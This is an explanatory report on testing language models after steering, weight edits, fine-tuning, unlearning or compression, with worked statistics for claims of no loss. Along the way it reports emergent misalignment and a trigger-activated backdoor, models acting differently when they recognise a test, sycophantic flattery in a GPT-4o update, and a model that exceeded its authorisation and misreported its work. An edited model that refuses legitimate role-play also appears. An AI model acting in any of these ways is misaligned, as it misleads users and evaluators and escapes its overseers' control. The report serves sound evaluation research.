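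Canesse and colleagues also tested Llama-4-Scout, a large model for this literature, with 109 billion weights in total. AlphaSteer lowered the share of harmless prompts the model answered from 98.6% to 74.8%. Conditional steering kept that share at 94.6%, but the model then refused only 44.6% of the harmful prompts. The best method on a small model may therefore be a poor choice for a larger one. A classifier graded all these answers and agreed with human raters on 92.6% of a sample of 202.

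### Side effects across safety behaviours

A change that targets one safety behaviour can also affect others that seem unrelated. In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) used five methods to steer three small open models on harmfulness, hallucination or bias, and measured the effects on 17 datasets. Besides the three targets, the datasets covered reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as sycophancy.

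They summarised the side effects, which they call entanglement, as the root mean square of the changes in score on all datasets outside the target. If the scores on three datasets stay the same and the score on a fourth changes by 20 points, the root mean square is √(20²/4) = 10, while the plain average is 5. Squaring gives large changes more weight and stops gains from cancelling losses. Because a gain counts as much as a loss of the same size, a high figure does not by itself show harm.

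Entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2% throughout. Social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed most, with entanglement above 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and around 5% on the other two models. In the worst case, a social behaviour degraded by 76%. The two reasoning datasets were therefore among the least informative for detecting side effects, although reasoning is what developers tend to report.

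The direction of a side effect can depend on the model. When Siu and colleagues steered against hallucinations, Gemma-2-2B's answers moved to the political left, while Llama-3.1-8B's moved to the right. In Llama, a conditional version of the steering, meant to limit side effects, also made the model more willing to answer harmful requests and more explicitly biased. These effects would have been hard to predict from a test of the same method on a different model.

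Fine-tuning may make steering less precise. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, an ICML 2025 workshop paper, compares steering against social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. In the pretrained models, steering suppressed stereotypical outputs, as intended. In the fine-tuned ones, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, and this difference was not visible in the aggregate metrics. The paper hypothesises that fine-tuning confines activations to fewer directions, so that a single steering intervention affects more behaviours. Most deployed assistants are fine-tuned, so a steering method that looks precise on a base model may not be precise on them.

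### Does editing the weights do less damage?

Storing a change in the weights does not make it more selective than steering. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) tests a method for making models answer truthfully when a prompt orders them to lie. The researchers ran each model on pairs of prompts, one asking for a false answer to a question and the other for a truthful answer to the same question, and looked for activations that were much stronger when the prompt asked for a false answer. They then rescaled the 4% of weights in each matrix that scored highest on a combination of weight size and this difference in activation. The method needs only forward passes and no training.

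On a benchmark of instructed lying, the edit raised the average rate of honest answers across five models from 63.0% to 84.9%, while steering raised it to 78.7%. The edit also had larger side effects. The table shows the change in scores on MMLU and on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a required format.

| Change in points | MMLU, edit | MMLU, steering | IFEval, edit | IFEval, steering |
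|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −8.4 | −8.3 | −9.8 | −6.5 |
| Phi-4-mini | −3.0 | +0.1 | −12.0 | −1.1 |
| Falcon3-3B | −2.6 | −2.1 | −6.1 | −0.6 |
| OLMo-2-1B | −2.2 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.7 | +0.3 | −4.5 | −2.2 |
| Average | −3.4 | −1.8 | −6.2 | −2.0 |

The honesty comparison used a larger OLMo model, with seven billion weights. The two methods did not achieve the same target effect, so the table does not show that weight edits are inherently more harmful. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also compared edits spread over many layers with steering at a single layer. When they steered at several layers instead, honesty on this benchmark rose slightly but stayed below the level achieved by the edit.

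Part of the loss seems avoidable. The researchers had considered only settings that raised perplexity by less than 15%, and this check missed the eight-point loss on Llama. When they chose the settings for every method again, this time also requiring MMLU to stay within two points on validation questions, the edit still beat the best alternative by 7.7 points on average. A capability test is therefore more useful while engineers are choosing a setting than afterward.

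Some of the damage was to behavior closely related to what the edit targeted. The researchers gave the models 150 legitimate requests for false statements, such as playing a character who holds a mistaken belief. In role-play, the original Llama model complied 98% of the time and the edited one 54%, usually because the edited model corrected the character's mistake. Across all 150 requests, steering reduced Llama's compliance by 33 percentage points and the edit reduced it by 29. A support assistant with a similar problem might keep stating the refund policy correctly when asked to play a confused customer in a training exercise.

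### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

In the studies so far, the side effects mostly appeared in behaviours plausibly related to the target. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour with no obvious connection to the training examples, which is called emergent misalignment.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example by arguing that AI should enslave humans or by offering harmful advice. The original model gave none. On a broader set that they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. GPT-4o itself graded the answers, so these figures too depend on a model's judgement.

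The effect did not appear in two control experiments. In one, the model was fine-tuned on secure code. In the other, it was fine-tuned on the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. What the model learned must therefore have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. An engineer who checked only whether the fine-tuned model could still write working programs would have no reason to expect the effect.

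The researchers also trained a version that produced insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. Its broader misbehaviour appeared almost only with the trigger. A clean result on ordinary prompts, however many are tested, is therefore weak evidence that an altered model from an untrusted source lacks such misbehaviour.

Later work has reproduced the effect in other models and with other data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining almost entirely coherent. The effect appeared in a model with only half a billion weights, and a single rank-one adapter was enough to produce it in a larger model.

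In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a team at OpenAI (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the effect after fine-tuning on several kinds of incorrect advice and after reinforcement learning. They traced much of it to internal features that resemble a character or persona, and could use one of these features to predict whether a model would misbehave. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. This side effect therefore takes little data to repair once someone has found it, but the repair is another change to the model and needs its own tests.

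These experiments include some of the few results on a widely deployed model. But the training data were deliberately bad, and ordinary business data may never produce an effect this large. The warmth training by Ibrahim and colleagues, which made models less accurate, is closer to what companies do.

### What a model loses when it unlearns

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides a widely used measurement of the side effects of unlearning. It introduced a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Its unlearning method, RMU, fine-tunes a few layers so that dangerous text produces activations along a random direction, while activations for ordinary text stay close to those of the original model.

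On Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions. With four options per question, guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

The MMLU average was too broad to show which subjects the model had got worse at. The model kept most of its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of its introductory knowledge of virology and computer security, which the researchers had not wanted to remove. If all 57 MMLU subjects count equally, a loss of 30 points in two of them lowers the average by about one point. The model could therefore lose knowledge that a hospital or a security firm depends on with little change in its average score.

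Even the separate scores can be too optimistic. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, made small, harmless changes to the questions in several unlearning benchmarks. They found that some supposedly removed information was still accessible, and that some knowledge the models should have kept had degraded much more than the original tests indicated. Tests with separate questions for what the model should forget and what it should keep can miss this damage, because real users often mix the two in a single request.

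## What must a test of the altered model cover?

A test finds losses only in the behaviour it covers, and nobody can list everything a general-purpose model does. Engineers can count the functions they haven't retested in a payroll program because its specification lists them. No such list exists for a language model's "unrelated" behaviour, which is everything apart from the target effect, including behaviour that nobody would think to name.

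OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a trained habit that spread beyond its intended setting. OpenAI had trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could choose, and a reward in that training happened to favour metaphors about creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. A later analysis found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest. But during training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt. Staff and users noticed the habit from reading answers, not from a falling test score. A more harmful habit, such as brushing off complaints, could spread the same way.

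### Building a test plan

The company with the support assistant can start by sampling recent customer conversations, sorting them by task, language and type of customer, and treating each group as a slice. The functions that customers rely on most become protected functions. The company shouldn't choose these by frequency alone, because reports of a stolen card may make up one conversation in a thousand and still matter more than all the questions about opening hours.

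The next step is to add functions the change is likely to affect. For an edit against flattery, these include accepting a valid correction and role-playing a mistaken customer, since earlier experiments damaged both. A company that has the model's weights can also use gradients and side-effect forecasts to look for others.

The test plan should cover safety behaviours whatever the change, using both ordinary and adversarial prompts. In Goyal and Daumé's experiments, steering barely reduced refusals of plain harmful requests but weakened refusals of disguised ones. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) offers a useful checklist of six risks. It is meant for products such as clinical research platforms, but it adapts easily to the support assistant.

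| Risk | Zhou's proposed test | Example for the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | Questions paired with facts the answer must contain | The refund answer must give thirty days |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Prompts to refuse or redirect | A customer asks which painkiller to take |
| Privacy and security | Invented personal data planted in documents, and hostile instructions hidden in text | The assistant must not repeat a planted card number |
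| Bias | Pairs of prompts that differ only in the person described | Two customers of different ages make the same complaint |
| Instability under change | A frozen regression suite | Last year's failures, rerun on the altered model |
| Adversarial misuse | Successful attacks by testers, kept as permanent tests | A caller poses as an employee to get an account history |

The frozen regression suite is a small, fixed set of tests drawn from the other categories, covering core tasks and earlier failures. Zhou would rerun it after any change to the model, its provider, the prompt templates or the ranking of retrieved documents, and after major updates to the documents. A new factual error, a weaker refusal, a leak or a worse result on bias counts as a failure, but a change in wording alone does not. The framework combines earlier research, regulators' expectations and experience with one product,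 so it is better used as a checklist than as evidence that such a suite catches most faults.

Finally, the plan needs a broad random sample of prompts to catch changes that nobody thought to test for. People can compare the two models' answers side by side without knowing which model wrote which, and software can list the words and phrases whose frequency changed most. Such a list could have revealed the goblins even if nobody suspected them. Each release needs a new sample, because engineers who keep tuning a model against the same prompts will eventually fit it to them.

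### What each measure can miss

The company also has to decide what to measure on these prompts. Each of the usual measures has a blind spot.

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Shares of right answers | Losses that gains elsewhere cancel |
| Answer-level agreement | The two models' answers to each question | Changes in confidence behind the same answer |
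| Output divergence | Probabilities assigned to each next token | Whether the difference matters to anyone |
| Calibration | Stated confidence and actual accuracy | Which particular answers are wrong |
| Long multi-step tasks | Completion of the whole task | Unsafe shortcuts on the way to a correct result |
| Consistency under rephrasing | Answers before and after a harmless rewording | Answers that are consistently wrong |

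Output divergence is the most sensitive of these measures. A common version is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible next tokens (words or parts of words), where p is the original model's probability and q the altered model's. Suppose the original gives "thirty" a probability of 0.6, "ninety" 0.3 and everything else 0.1, while the altered model gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Both still answer "thirty", so accuracy and agreement don't change, but the divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.023. It would be the same if the two words were the interchangeable "Hello" and "Hi", so engineers can use divergence to decide where to look, but not to judge whether they have found a problem. Calculating it also requires the models' probabilities, which a deployer often can't see.

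A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Suppose both models get 90 of 100 questions right, but the original reports 90% confidence on average and the altered model 99%. If the company passes a question to a human whenever confidence falls below 95%, customers may start receiving wrong answers that staff used to catch. Good calibration isn't enough either. A model that reported 90% confidence on every question would be perfectly calibrated here, but its confidence wouldn't help the company decide which answers to check. Anand's risk-coverage measure is useful because it tests whether a model's confidence can guide that decision.

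Long tasks can magnify small losses in accuracy. If a task has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes without an error 61% of the time. At 98%, it does so 36% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one, which is too pessimistic for most agents. Still, a test made of single questions could show a one-point loss where users see a much larger one on long tasks.

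The most relevant tool for testing consistency under rephrasing is ALTERON, which Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026, *Alteron*) built to compare successive versions of a text classifier. It alters test inputs in ways that should affect the label predictably. For instance, extra spaces or a typing error should not change the label, while an added "not" may reverse it. ALTERON then takes the examples that both versions classified correctly before the alterations and measures how much less often the new version behaves as expected on the altered copies than the old one does. If the drop exceeds a set threshold, the tool flags a regression and can block the release if the affected behaviour is important enough.

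Hossain and colleagues put a small language classifier through three updates: retraining, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) and quantization. They tested each update on nine combinations of dataset and test type, which gave 27 reports. ALTERON flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. In one case, retraining raised accuracy at judging how two sentences relate from 46.5% to 72.6%. But on 7,513 examples that both versions got right, the share whose label stayed the same when extra spaces were added fell from 69.1% to 44.7%. Distillation caused the most regressions, and quantization caused only one.

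This was a pilot on small classifiers, and the first version in that example was weak, so the numbers may not carry over to a chat assistant. The tool can also miss gradual losses, because each version that passes becomes the baseline for the next one. With a threshold of five points, five releases that each lose four points would all pass, for a total loss of twenty. A company that updates its assistant often should also compare every version with the same original model.

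### A missing slice in GPT-4o

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

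OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and the safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. Staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work wasn't yet part of the launch process. Some expert testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against good results from a trial with a small group of users and decided to launch.

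The user trial was a poor safeguard here because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward also used. If people rate agreeable answers highly, training on ratings makes the model more agreeable, and a trial that counts ratings shows this as an improvement. A test for side effects needs at least one measure that the model was not trained to improve.

Before withdrawing the update, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. It then promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a release, even on qualitative evidence alone. OpenAI also acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. Its list of things to protect no longer matched how people used the model, which can happen even if the model never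 changes.

Respect for permissions is an obvious function to test after any change meant to make an agent more persistent. OpenAI's tests covered it in September 2026, when the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness". But according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), it fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* adds that it did worse than its predecessor in both areas and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope.

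### Testing something other than the deployed system

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, got worse answers because of faults in the software and servers that run the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes these faults in unusual detail.

The first fault sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change to how traffic was balanced then raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

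A second fault, on servers with Google's TPU chips, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious syntax errors. The third fault was in a fast, approximate method for picking out the most probable next tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. An earlier workaround had hidden this bug until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. After that, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

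Anthropic admits that its evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Averaging would have hidden much of it anyway. Suppose 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and half of those produce a wrong answer that would otherwise have been right. A benchmark run through the live system would score 0.4 points lower, which is easy to mistake for noise, and one run on a separate, healthy copy would show no drop. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on its production systems.

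An altered model can fail in the same way. Engineers may test a fine-tuned model at full precision and then deploy a 4-bit version, or test a steering vector in research software and deploy it in another program. The final test should use the servers, software, standing instructions and sampling settings that customers will get. Zhou's triggers for rerunning the regression suite don't include changes to serving software or hardware, so a change in traffic balancing would not have led to a rerun. But Zhou separately recommends periodically rerunning selected tests on live systems, which might have caught the problem.

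Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another series of problems with Claude Code, in spring 2026, to three product changes. One, in March, lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, which users disliked. Another, later that month, was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the tool kept clearing it on every turn, so Claude worked with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. A test that starts every task in a new session could not trigger this bug. Two unrelated internal experiments also made it hard to reproduce.

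The third change was an instruction to keep the model's final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction. It has since promised to run broad evaluations for every change to the model's instructions and to have more of its staff use the exact public version.

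Users can sometimes see such changes in their own records. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of her Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from studying code first to editing it first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her claims, but her approach is good for long tasks because it examines how the model works as well as whether it finishes.

### Faults in the tests themselves

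Even a well-chosen test can misgrade individual answers. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports, and for a time it was a standard measure of coding ability. Each task comes with hidden tests that the model's code must pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

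They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the full set. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required a particular implementation. For example, many valid solutions failed one task because its tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

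These faults make a loss harder to see. If the original model and the altered model both fail the faulty tasks, the altered model can't score lower on them. With 16% of the tasks faulty, a 5-point loss on the remaining tasks appears as a 4.2-point loss on the full set.

OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the reference solution or exact details of the description for some tasks, presumably from training. Memorised solutions can therefore hide damage to an altered model's programming skill by keeping its score from falling. The score can also fall because the change erased those solutions, even if the skill is intact.

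OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but retracted that advice later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Some have the same faults as tasks in the older benchmark, while others have tests so thin that an incomplete fix can pass. Thin tests were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to human reviewers, and in 4.1% according to OpenAI's automated review. They especially undermine a claim that a model lost no capabilities, because an altered model could start leaving work unfinished and keep its score.

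Two scores with the same benchmark name may come from different tests. Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which also labels the benchmark "Flawed". In February 2026, Epoch also made major changes to the software through which models attempt the tasks. A company should therefore rerun the original model alongside the altered one instead of relying on a published score.

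### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 worked on a task whose hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from a later release of the software and added, "Hidden tests will check new behavior," though nobody had shown it the tests. This shows that a model can take the presence of a grader into account, but one example isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

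This matters most for safety behaviours. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 90% when it doesn't, and it recognises half of the test prompts. Its measured refusal rate is 94.5%. Now suppose an alteration lowers the second rate to 85% but makes the model recognise 90% of the test prompts. The measured rate rises to 97.6%, so the company would report an improvement even though the model had become less safe in ordinary use. Comparing the altered model with the original doesn't remove this error, because the alteration changed how often the model recognises tests.

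Betley and colleagues trained a model to misbehave almost only when a trigger was present, which is an extreme case of the same problem. For less extreme cases, the company can take its test prompts from real conversations, with personal details replaced, and send them through the same route as customers' messages. It can also compare the results with a reviewed sample of live answers. If the altered model refuses far more often on the test than on similar requests from customers, the test score is not a reliable guide to its behaviour in use.

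## How much test data does a claim of no loss require?

Suppose the company with the support assistant has a sound set of test questions. It asks both models 200 billing questions and sorts the results into a two-by-two table.

| | Altered model right | Altered model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 150 | 18 |
| Original model wrong | 10 | 22 |

The original model gets 168 questions right, or 84%, and the altered model gets 160, or 80%. The company runs a significance test, gets a p-value of 0.09 and reports "no significant drop". The p-value is the probability of seeing a loss at least this large if the two models were equally accurate, and by convention a loss counts as significant only when the p-value is below 0.05. The company's data are therefore compatible with no loss, but also with a loss of eight points.

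"No significant drop" is weak evidence because a small test can miss a real drop. If the true loss is four points and 14% of answers change between right and wrong, as here, a test of 200 questions misses the loss more than half the time. Had the company found the same proportions with 2,000 questions, the p-value would have been about one in a million. A company that only has to report "no significant drop" is therefore more likely to pass if it tests fewer questions.

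Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, calculate how often two rules would release an altered model that has lost 20 points when the largest acceptable loss is 5 points. The test is so small that its result has a standard error of 10 points. A rule that releases the model unless the test detects harm would release it 56% of the time. A rule that releases it only if the test rules out a loss of more than 5 points would do so less than 0.1% of the time.

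### Comparing the models question by question

Detecting harm is still useful, such as when engineers want to find a bug in new serving software. The best simple method uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. In the table above, 28 answers changed in this way. If the models were equally accurate, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The chance of 18 or more losses among 28 changes would then be 9.2%, which is the company's p-value.

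Quinn McNemar published the original version of this test in 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) adapted it to language models in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*. Their version uses exact coin-toss probabilities instead of an approximation. It also counts only losses as evidence against the altered model, which makes the test more sensitive to losses.

Comparing the models question by question also reduces the uncertainty. If the company treated its two scores as results from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be 3.8 points. With the paired table, it is 2.6 points, because both models get many of the same questions right or wrong and this shared variation cancels.

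Kübler and colleagues at Amazon first used the test on changes that should have had no effect. They ran Llama-3.1 8B on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks, then repeated the run with the same settings, with different serving software, on one chip instead of eight, and on an older type of chip. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers switched between right and wrong, even though the model always chose its most probable next token. Rounding errors depend on the order in which hardware adds numbers, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses. The test flagged none of these runs, which was correct because the model itself had not changed.

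It did flag a version of the model that stored part of its working memory in 8 bits. That version lost only 0.79 points on average, but there were so many questions that the p-value was 0.00002. Another 8-bit version had almost as much churn, 8.7% compared with 9.0%, but no loss in accuracy. A fixed limit on churn would have treated the two versions alike.

Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine results from several benchmarks. The pooled test adds up the losses and gains from all benchmarks, so it works best when the damage is widespread. The max-drop test uses the benchmark with the clearest loss and works best when only one is affected. Fisher's method combines the separate p-values and falls between the other two. They flag a model if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 0.05.

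This rule can raise the rate of false alarms to as much as 15%. Their most striking result is the loss of just 0.3 points that they report detecting in Llama-3.3 70B, where the three p-values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. A strict correction for running three tests would require a p-value below 0.017, and none of these is that low. The loss may well be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the 0.79-point loss in the smaller model.

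Engineers can also save computing time by leaving out questions whose results are unlikely to change. Kübler and colleagues ran the original Llama-3.1 8B ten times on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with some randomness in its word choice. On 5,604 of the 12,032 questions, the model was always right or always wrong. Leaving these out cut the test nearly in half, and the remaining questions still included 86% of the changed answers in one compressed version and 89% in another. This works well for compression, which mostly changes answers the model was unsure of. It is riskier for an edit or unlearning, which can make the model fail questions it always got right before.

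### Ruling out a loss larger than the margin

To support a claim of no loss, the company has to reverse the starting assumption. In a non-inferiority test, it assumes that the altered model has lost at least the margin unless the data make this implausible. The model passes if the observed loss plus 1.645 standard errors is below the margin. A model whose true loss equals the margin then passes only about 5% of the time.

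Suppose the margin is two points. In the 200-question test, the observed loss is 4 points and the standard error is 2.6, so the upper limit is about 8.3 points and the model fails. Suppose the company then alters the model again and tests the new version on 2,200 fresh questions. It loses 160 correct answers and gains 148. The observed loss is 0.55 points and the standard error is 0.80, so the upper limit is 1.86 points and the new version passes.

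An equivalence test also rules out a gain larger than the margin. *Equivalence Tests* describes the standard procedure, called TOST ("two one-sided tests"), which tests each direction separately and requires both tests to pass. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* credits it to Schuirmann and Westlake, and drug regulators use it to compare generic medicines with the originals. Passing at the 5% level means that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin on both sides. For the 2,200 questions, that interval runs from a gain of 0.77 points to a loss of 1.86, so the model passes this test too.

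For accuracy on billing questions, a non-inferiority test is enough, because nobody minds if the altered model does better. An equivalence test suits behaviours that can go wrong in either direction, such as refusing requests. An assistant that refuses fewer requests may be answering harmful ones, and one that refuses more may be turning away legitimate customers. An equivalence test also suits a compressed model sold as a drop-in replacement.

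The company has to choose the margin itself, because statistics cannot determine how much loss is acceptable. If customers ask 100,000 billing questions a month, a two-point loss means 2,000 more wrong answers, and the company has to decide whether it can accept that. It must decide before seeing the results, because otherwise it can always choose a margin slightly larger than the upper limit it got.

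### Calculating the number of questions

The number of questions needed depends on the margin and the churn. Each question scores +1 if the altered model loses a correct answer, −1 if it gains one, and 0 otherwise. The loss is the average of these scores. If the true loss is zero, the variance of the scores equals the churn, because the squared score is 1 for every changed answer and 0 for the rest. The standard error of the measured loss over n questions is then √(churn/n).

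To pass a non-inferiority test, the observed loss must be at least z_α standard errors below the margin, where z_α = 1.645 limits the chance of passing a model at the margin to 5%. An altered model with no true loss can still fail through bad luck. The chance that such a model passes is the power of the test. In 80% of tests, its observed loss will be less than 0.84 standard errors, and this number is z_β. The margin therefore has to be at least z_α + z_β standard errors wide, which gives

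n = (z_α + z_β)² × churn / margin²

With a churn of 0.14 and a margin of 0.02, the formula gives 2,164 questions. A margin of 0.01 requires four times as many, 8,656, and a margin of 0.03 requires 962.

Singh uses this formula in the compression audit and presents the results as the number of questions an equivalence test needs for 80% power. Those numbers are right for a non-inferiority test but too small for an equivalence test. Even if the true difference is zero, an equivalence test can fail because the measured loss or the measured gain is too large. With z_β = 0.84, each happens 20% of the time, so the power is only about 60%. Reaching 80% means limiting each to 10%, which requires z_β = 1.28 and raises the numbers to about 2,998 questions for a two-point margin and 11,990 for one point.

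Singh also measured typical churn on eleven benchmarks, using published results for compressed models. The table shows how many questions a two-point margin requires on three of those benchmarks. The equivalence figures include the correction.

| Benchmark | Median churn | Questions for non-inferiority | Questions for equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
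| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 2,998 |

A harder benchmark does not necessarily need more questions. The original models typically scored 37% on GPQA and 49% on MMLU, but compression changed fewer results on GPQA. A benchmark can also have too few questions. The GSM8K test set has 1,319, enough to show non-inferiority at the median churn but not equivalence. Singh found churn of 19.8% or more in the worst quarter of cases, where even a non-inferiority test would need over 3,000 questions.

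These numbers assume that the altered model has lost nothing. If its true loss is one point and the margin is two, only one point separates them, so the test needs about four times as many questions. The numbers are also for compression, and fine-tuning or an edit may cause much more churn. The company should therefore first measure its own altered model's churn on a small sample that it doesn't reuse in the final test.

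A claim about individual slices requires far more questions than a claim about the average, because each slice needs its own. At 14% churn and a two-point margin, ten slices need 21,640 questions in total. A company with only 200 questions in a slice can solve the formula for the smallest margin it can realistically test, which is about 6.6 points at the same churn. If it can't accept a loss that large, it needs more questions or should not make the claim.

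Rewording the same questions doesn't help much. If the 2,164 questions are 541 questions in four wordings each, and each model gets all four wordings right or all four wrong, the company has a sample of 541. Conversations from the same customer or about the same document can overlap in a similar way. The calculation also treats the test questions as a random sample of what users will ask, so it doesn't account for how billing questions in a public benchmark differ from those the company's own customers ask.

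Many answers are scored on a scale rather than marked right or wrong, such as a reply that a judge rates from 1 to 4 for politeness. The formula still works if the company replaces the churn with the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on each question. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 and the margin is 0.1 points, a non-inferiority test needs about 396 questions. Singh derives this extension but has not tried it on real data, and warns that an inconsistent judge increases the number of questions needed. It is also hard to say what a tenth of a point means to a customer.

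### What published claims leave out

The churn figures come from Singh's 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals. The median churn was 12.0% and the median net change in score was 2.2 points, so about five times as many answers changed as you would expect from the net change alone. Some of the comparisons come from a public leaderboard and cover models that volunteers compressed around 2023. The rest cover newer releases by a single vendor.

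| Result, as a share of comparisons | Volunteers' models | Vendor's models |
|---|---|---|
| Passed an equivalence test with a two-point margin | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Showed a significant difference | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

The newer models changed only about a third as much, yet an even larger share of their comparisons could show neither a difference nor equivalence. Many of these comparisons use only a few questions on a single school subject, so they are weak evidence of what a full benchmark could show.

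Too little data was rarely the main problem in the 16 published claims of equivalence that Singh audited. Singh could estimate the required sample size for 11 of them, and 10 of those had enough questions for a two-point margin on the overall score. They still have enough after the correction for equivalence, because their tests were large enough to detect losses of one point or less. The eleventh, from the paper that introduced GPTQ (a method for compressing models to 4 bits or fewer), had 1,838 questions when Singh's formula required 2,010, but the required number depends on a churn rate that Singh had to estimate from similar models.

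Most of the developers had collected enough data, but none had declared a margin. Ten described the loss only in words such as "negligible", and six gave a figure they had calculated after the test. None had released the question-by-question results behind its claim, though a file of these is typically only a few megabytes. Without those results, an outsider can't calculate the churn or run a paired test, however many questions the developer used. Singh worked alone and used a language model to extract the claims, then resolved discrepancies by hand, so it would help to have a second person check the counts.

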